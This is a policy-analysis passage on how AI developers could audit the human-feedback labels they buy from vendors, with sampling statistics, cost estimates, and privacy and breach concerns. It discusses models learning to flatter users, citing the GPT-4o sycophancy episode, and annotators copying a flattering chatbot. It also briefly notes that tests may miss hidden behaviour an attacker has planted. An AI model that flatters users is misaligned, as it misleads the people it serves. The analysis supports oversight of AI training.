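A vendor could pay a living wage, give everyone a secure contract and have thorough written procedures, while its annotators copy the choices of a chatbot that favors flattery because they have found that those choices always get approved. Fairwork could give this vendor full marks, and the developer buying the labels could accurately describe the official labeling method to the EU. In TRUST's market, the copied labels would probably score higher than honest ones. The developer might notice the problem if it compared the labels with those of an independent panel, but none of these schemes would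 require it to do so or to tell anyone what it found.

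## What would a stronger audit look like, and what would it still miss?

To get an independent check of the judgments it buys, a developer would have to combine methods that have worked elsewhere. Much of the evidence for those methods comes from factories, so its relevance to labeling depends on how the work is similar.

### How far the comparison with factories holds

Unlike conditions in a factory, a label stays the same after delivery, which is the most helpful difference for an auditor. Factory managers could hide young workers because auditors saw the factory only on the day of the visit. An auditor of labels can draw her sample after the annotators have finished, when the vendor can no longer take special care over the items she will check. Back-checks are also more exact, because a second annotator judges the same two replies as the first. In Gujarat, according to Duflo and colleagues,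 the median back-check took place six days after the audit, and a plant's smoke could change in that time.

Labeling also leaves more records than sewing does, so a vendor can't easily use missing time cards as an excuse. But consistent records can still be false. The Indian factory's false medical certificates matched its employee list, and annotators who click an absent colleague's mouse create orderly activity logs that wrongly show the colleague at work.

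AI developers also have a selfish reason to act when an audit finds problems, because bad labels damage their own product. They should be less tempted to ignore their auditors than Tod's allegedly was. This incentive is weaker when the labels teach a model to flatter users than when they teach it to give wrong legal advice, because users may like the flattery and the developer may see only good metrics.

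Remote work also makes an auditor's job harder. About 96 percent of the jobs listed on December 5 in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) were remote, so there is usually no building to inspect. That makes hidden subcontracting an even bigger worry than it was in the clothing industry. But an auditor can interview annotators at home by video, out of their managers' sight. Factory auditors seldom had time for private interviews.

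Workforces also change quickly. The Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes the experience of Katya, the annotator who found Mercor through LinkedIn. Her first project was paused after two days and canceled a few days later. Her next offer gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and the training session, on a Sunday evening. A yearly audit would miss both projects. Short projects also weaken the threat of lost orders, which at Gap worked mainly on companies that had been suppliers for at least six years.

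At V.K. Garment, one buyer learned about the workers' payslips and the others probably didn't. Secrecy about clients makes this problem worse. Developers that hide their orders from one another can't easily boycott a vendor together, as the brands in the Bangladesh Accord could.

The comparison is weakest for value judgments, because they have no answer key. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could work for identity checks and factual labels, but not for judgments of tact.

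### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer orders 100,000 comparisons from a vendor with 1,000 annotators, who each complete about 100. The audit described here is an inference from the evidence on factories, pollution and online work. Some of its parts have worked in other settings, but nobody has tested the whole audit.

A stronger audit starts before annotation does, with how the auditor is chosen and paid. Several developers pay into a common pool, which assigns an auditor at random and pays a fixed fee. The fee has to be high enough to cover honest work. Plants in Gujarat's old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a thorough one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or left the business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Duflo and colleagues paid 45,000 rupees on average, and more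 auditors volunteered than the study needed. A fixed fee also removes the price competition that an auditing expert described to Human Rights Watch, in which a firm that takes three days loses customers to one that takes half a day. It is unclear who would run the pool, because labeling has no equivalent of Gujarat's regulator.

While the work is under way, the auditor picks 75 active accounts at random and calls each user without warning. She confirms the person's identity, asks about a recent judgment and watches the person judge two new comparisons. If 4 percent of the accounts are rented and she recognizes every rented account she reaches, she has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.96^75) of finding at least one. If she recognizes only half of them, she needs about 149 calls for the same chance.

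A clean result would not rule out rented accounts, because a vendor with 20 of them would still have a 22 percent chance of passing all 75 calls. If the auditor finds three rented accounts, her best estimate of their overall share is 4 percent, but the true share could plausibly be between 1 and 11 percent.

She also runs a complaints channel, since annotators know things she can't see in the files, such as a manager's order to ignore the guidelines. Runyon recommends confidential reporting, independent investigators and help in several languages, and notes that reports of retaliation deter people from complaining. The vendor should never learn who complained. The developer and the vendor also have to waive the confidentiality terms that would make a complaint a breach of contract.

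After delivery, a panel of independent annotators relabels 1,000 comparisons, one from each of the vendor's annotators. The panel follows the same guidelines, sees none of the original labels and has no time limit. The auditor can count errors on factual questions, and on questions where careful people disagree, she compares the panel's totals with the vendor's. If 300 of the items concern candor and the panel prefers the honest answer 60 percent of the time, the vendor's figure has to differ by about 8 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. About 13 percent of the vendor's annotators would have to choose flattery every time to cause a gap that large, so a smaller group could easily escape notice.

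The panel could also miss annotators who copy a chatbot, if the chatbot's preferences match the panel's on average. To look for copying, the developer can send 500 of the candor comparisons to two annotators each. Careful people who judge independently and split 60 to 40 agree on 52 percent of such items. If half the annotators copied the same chatbot, and its choices split the same way, agreement would rise to about 64 percent. High agreement normally reflects well on a vendor, but here it could come from a chatbot or a shared rule of thumb, so it would need explaining.

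The auditor then examines the developer's rates, deadlines, instructions and rejection rules, using the panel's working times to judge whether the deadlines were realistic.

The auditor needs checking too, so the pool hires other people to repeat a fifth of the calls and the relabeling. It can also plant errors. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theory by David Rahman in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They judged the equivalent impractical for pollution, since the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. Planting errors is easy with labels, because the pool can put 20 plainly wrong ones into the auditor's sample, keep them out of the training data, and count how many she reports.

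Finally, the contract has to state in advance what will follow from each result. If the auditor meets two or more wrong people in 75 calls, it makes more sense to make another 200 calls than to fail the vendor immediately. Immediate failure would catch a vendor with 4 percent rented accounts about 81 percent of the time, but it would also fail one with 1 percent about 17 percent of the time. If the extra calls confirm the problem, the developer keeps the affected labels out of training and the vendor pays to replace them. After a second confirmed failure, the vendor loses the next order. The penalties should be lighter for problems the vendor reports itself, or it will stop looking for them. If the developer does leave, Runyon advises giving notice and helping with the transition, so that annotators who did nothing wrong don't suddenly lose their income.

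### What it would cost

AITraining.jobs gives a median advertised rate for annotators of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates across 49 platforms. If vendors pass on two-thirds of their revenue to annotators, as Mercor does, the developer pays about $75 an hour. SAI's *SA8000® Certification Costs* gives a range of roughly $400 to $1,500 a day for audits against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The estimate below uses $1,500. SAI's *Accreditation Fees* (2026) sets the same daily fee per auditor, before travel, for audits of the auditing firms themselves.

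The other figures are assumptions: ten minutes per comparison, half an hour per call, ten calls per auditor a day, and 15 days for complaints, records and the report.

| Part of the audit | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind relabeling of 1,000 comparisons | 167 hours at $75 | $12,500 |
| 500 comparisons labeled a second time | 83 hours at $75 | $6,250 |
| 75 live calls | 7.5 auditor days, plus annotators' pay | $13,125 |
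| Complaints, records and report | 15 auditor days | $22,500 |
| Repeating a fifth of the calls and relabeling | | $5,125 |
| Total | | $59,500 |

At the same rate, the 100,000 comparisons cost $1.25 million, so the audit adds just under 5 percent. The same money would buy about 4,800 more comparisons, with the same biases as the rest.

The percentage depends heavily on what annotators earn, because auditors cost about the same regardless. AITraining.jobs also reports that typical rates for English-language work range from $12 to $160 an hour, depending on the platform. At $12, the audit would add about 14 percent to the developer's bill, and at $160 it would add about 3 percent. Auditing is therefore hardest to justify for the cheapest feedback, where rushed work may be most likely.

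This is expensive by factory standards. Verner Wheelock, which sells SMETA audits, allows three days for a site with 501 to 1,000 employees, which would cost $1,200 to $4,500 at SAI's rates. Human Rights Watch cites a study of one large supplier whose audits cost between $645 and $3,700 each. The Gujarat reforms were also cheap, at about $580 extra per plant a year, including $180 for back-checks, according to Duflo and colleagues, who tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant. Developers have no similar estimate of the harm a labeling audit would prevent.

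### Secrets, surveillance and speed

Developers have good reason to worry about giving another outsider access. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through a corrupted version of LiteLLM, a widely used free software library. The corrupted version was available for only about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains that the theft may have exposed several rival developers' labeling methods at once, because they all used the same vendor. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

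Relabeling adds fairly little to this risk, because the panel sees 1 percent of the order and its members can sign the same agreements as any other annotator. The developer's rates and full instructions are more sensitive, so the auditor should read them on the developer's own computers and take away only her findings. The pool of auditors is harder to protect, because an auditor who works for several rivals becomes as attractive a target as Mercor was. Random assignment also prevents a developer from choosing someone it trusts. The developer could be allowed to reject an auditor with a conflict of interest, but every extra veto restores some of the choice that made Gujarat's old auditors lenient.

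Publication creates a similar conflict. An industry expert told Human Rights Watch that publishing audit reports would make everyone work more carefully. A labeling report could name the vendor and give its error rates without describing the tasks, but readers would then learn less about which kinds of judgment had gone wrong.

For annotators, the greater fear is surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that researchers found the tracking data at issue in the complaints could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes lawsuits alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, allegations that Mercor strongly disputes.

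The audit doesn't require any of this recording. Each annotator has a 7.5 percent chance of receiving one paid half-hour call, and the developer receives only the totals. The auditor shouldn't keep copies of identity documents either. The data stolen from Mercor reportedly included about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents.

Delay is easier to manage. Twenty people could finish the panel's 167 hours of relabeling in little more than a day, and four auditors could do the rest, apart from the back-checks, in about six working days. Relabeling can also begin with the first batches. A developer in a hurry may still start training before the report arrives, so the contract should bar it from using the labels until then. Projects that last only a few days don't suit this audit well, and a developer would do better to combine several into one sample.

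Vendors will also learn what auditors look for. A vendor can't prepare for items that the auditor picks after delivery, but it can find out which answers panels usually prefer and coach its annotators to give them. Account owners can stay near their phones and read up on their taskers' recent work. New panels, new questions and rotating auditors make this harder but don't prevent it. A vendor that has passed three times may be honest, or it may have learned how to pass. This is one reason to take seriously Human Rights Watch's advice that governments shouldn't let a passed audit shield companies from liability.

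### What no audit of a vendor can settle

Suppose the developer's guidelines tell annotators to prefer warm, encouraging replies, and both the vendor's annotators and the panel follow them carefully. The two groups' totals match and every caller is the right person, but the model still learns to flatter. The auditor could have a second panel judge the same items without the guidelines. That would show how much the guidelines changed the answers, but not which set of answers was better.

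Much of the feedback that shapes a model never passes through a vendor, including the user ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy and comparisons made by a developer's own staff. AI feedback has no human annotator to contact. Coyne argues that a model applying a written principle draws on word meanings and moral intuitions from its training text, so its verdicts combine the views of whoever wrote the principle with those of countless unknown writers. An auditor could have people relabel a sample of the model's choices, perhaps more easily than she could audit a vendor, but the developer would have to give her access.

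Deciding whose values should count is harder still. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly by whether applicants agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Both projects could pass the audit described here, although they gave different people control over the model's values.

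Passing an audit could even help a developer mislead the public. Coyne warns of developers that present annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control themselves, which makes responsibility for harm appear to shift away from the developer. Such a developer could reinforce that impression by advertising "independently audited human feedback." Coyne also discusses Collective Constitutional AI, a proposal in which an outside group, selected for example to represent the public, chooses the principles that a model applies. An auditor could check whether the group was selected fairly, but not whether it should have the final say.

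### Alternatives to auditing vendors

A developer could avoid much of this by employing annotators itself. It would know who they were, could give them enough time, and would avoid hidden subcontractors. At ten minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would keep about nine people busy for a year. But nine people are a very small sample. If two of them always chose flattery, they would reverse a 60–40 preference for honesty among the other seven. Employees can also consult chatbots, and they may learn their manager's tastes sooner than strangers would. Direct employment therefore suits work in which annotators apply the developer's own standard or need expertise that it can verify, but it is a poor way to find out what a varied public thinks.

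Replacing some human feedback with AI feedback would leave fewer human judgments to check. Coyne reports that in early studies AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. A developer could then pay for a few thousand supervised human comparisons and use them to check the AI's choices. But each human judgment would have more influence on the result, and an error in the judging model would affect every comparison in the same direction.

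Testing the finished model has the widest reach, because it can reveal flattery whether the cause was a vendor, a guideline, users' ratings or another model. A developer that could use only one safeguard against sycophancy should probably choose this one, which OpenAI lacked before the GPT-4o episode. But tests cover only behavior that someone thought to look for, so they could miss a hidden behavior that an attacker has planted. Somebody also has to decide which replies in the test count as flattery, which again raises the question of whose judgment to trust. A developer that finds flattery still has to work out where it came from, which is much easier if it knows who judged the training data and under what instructions.
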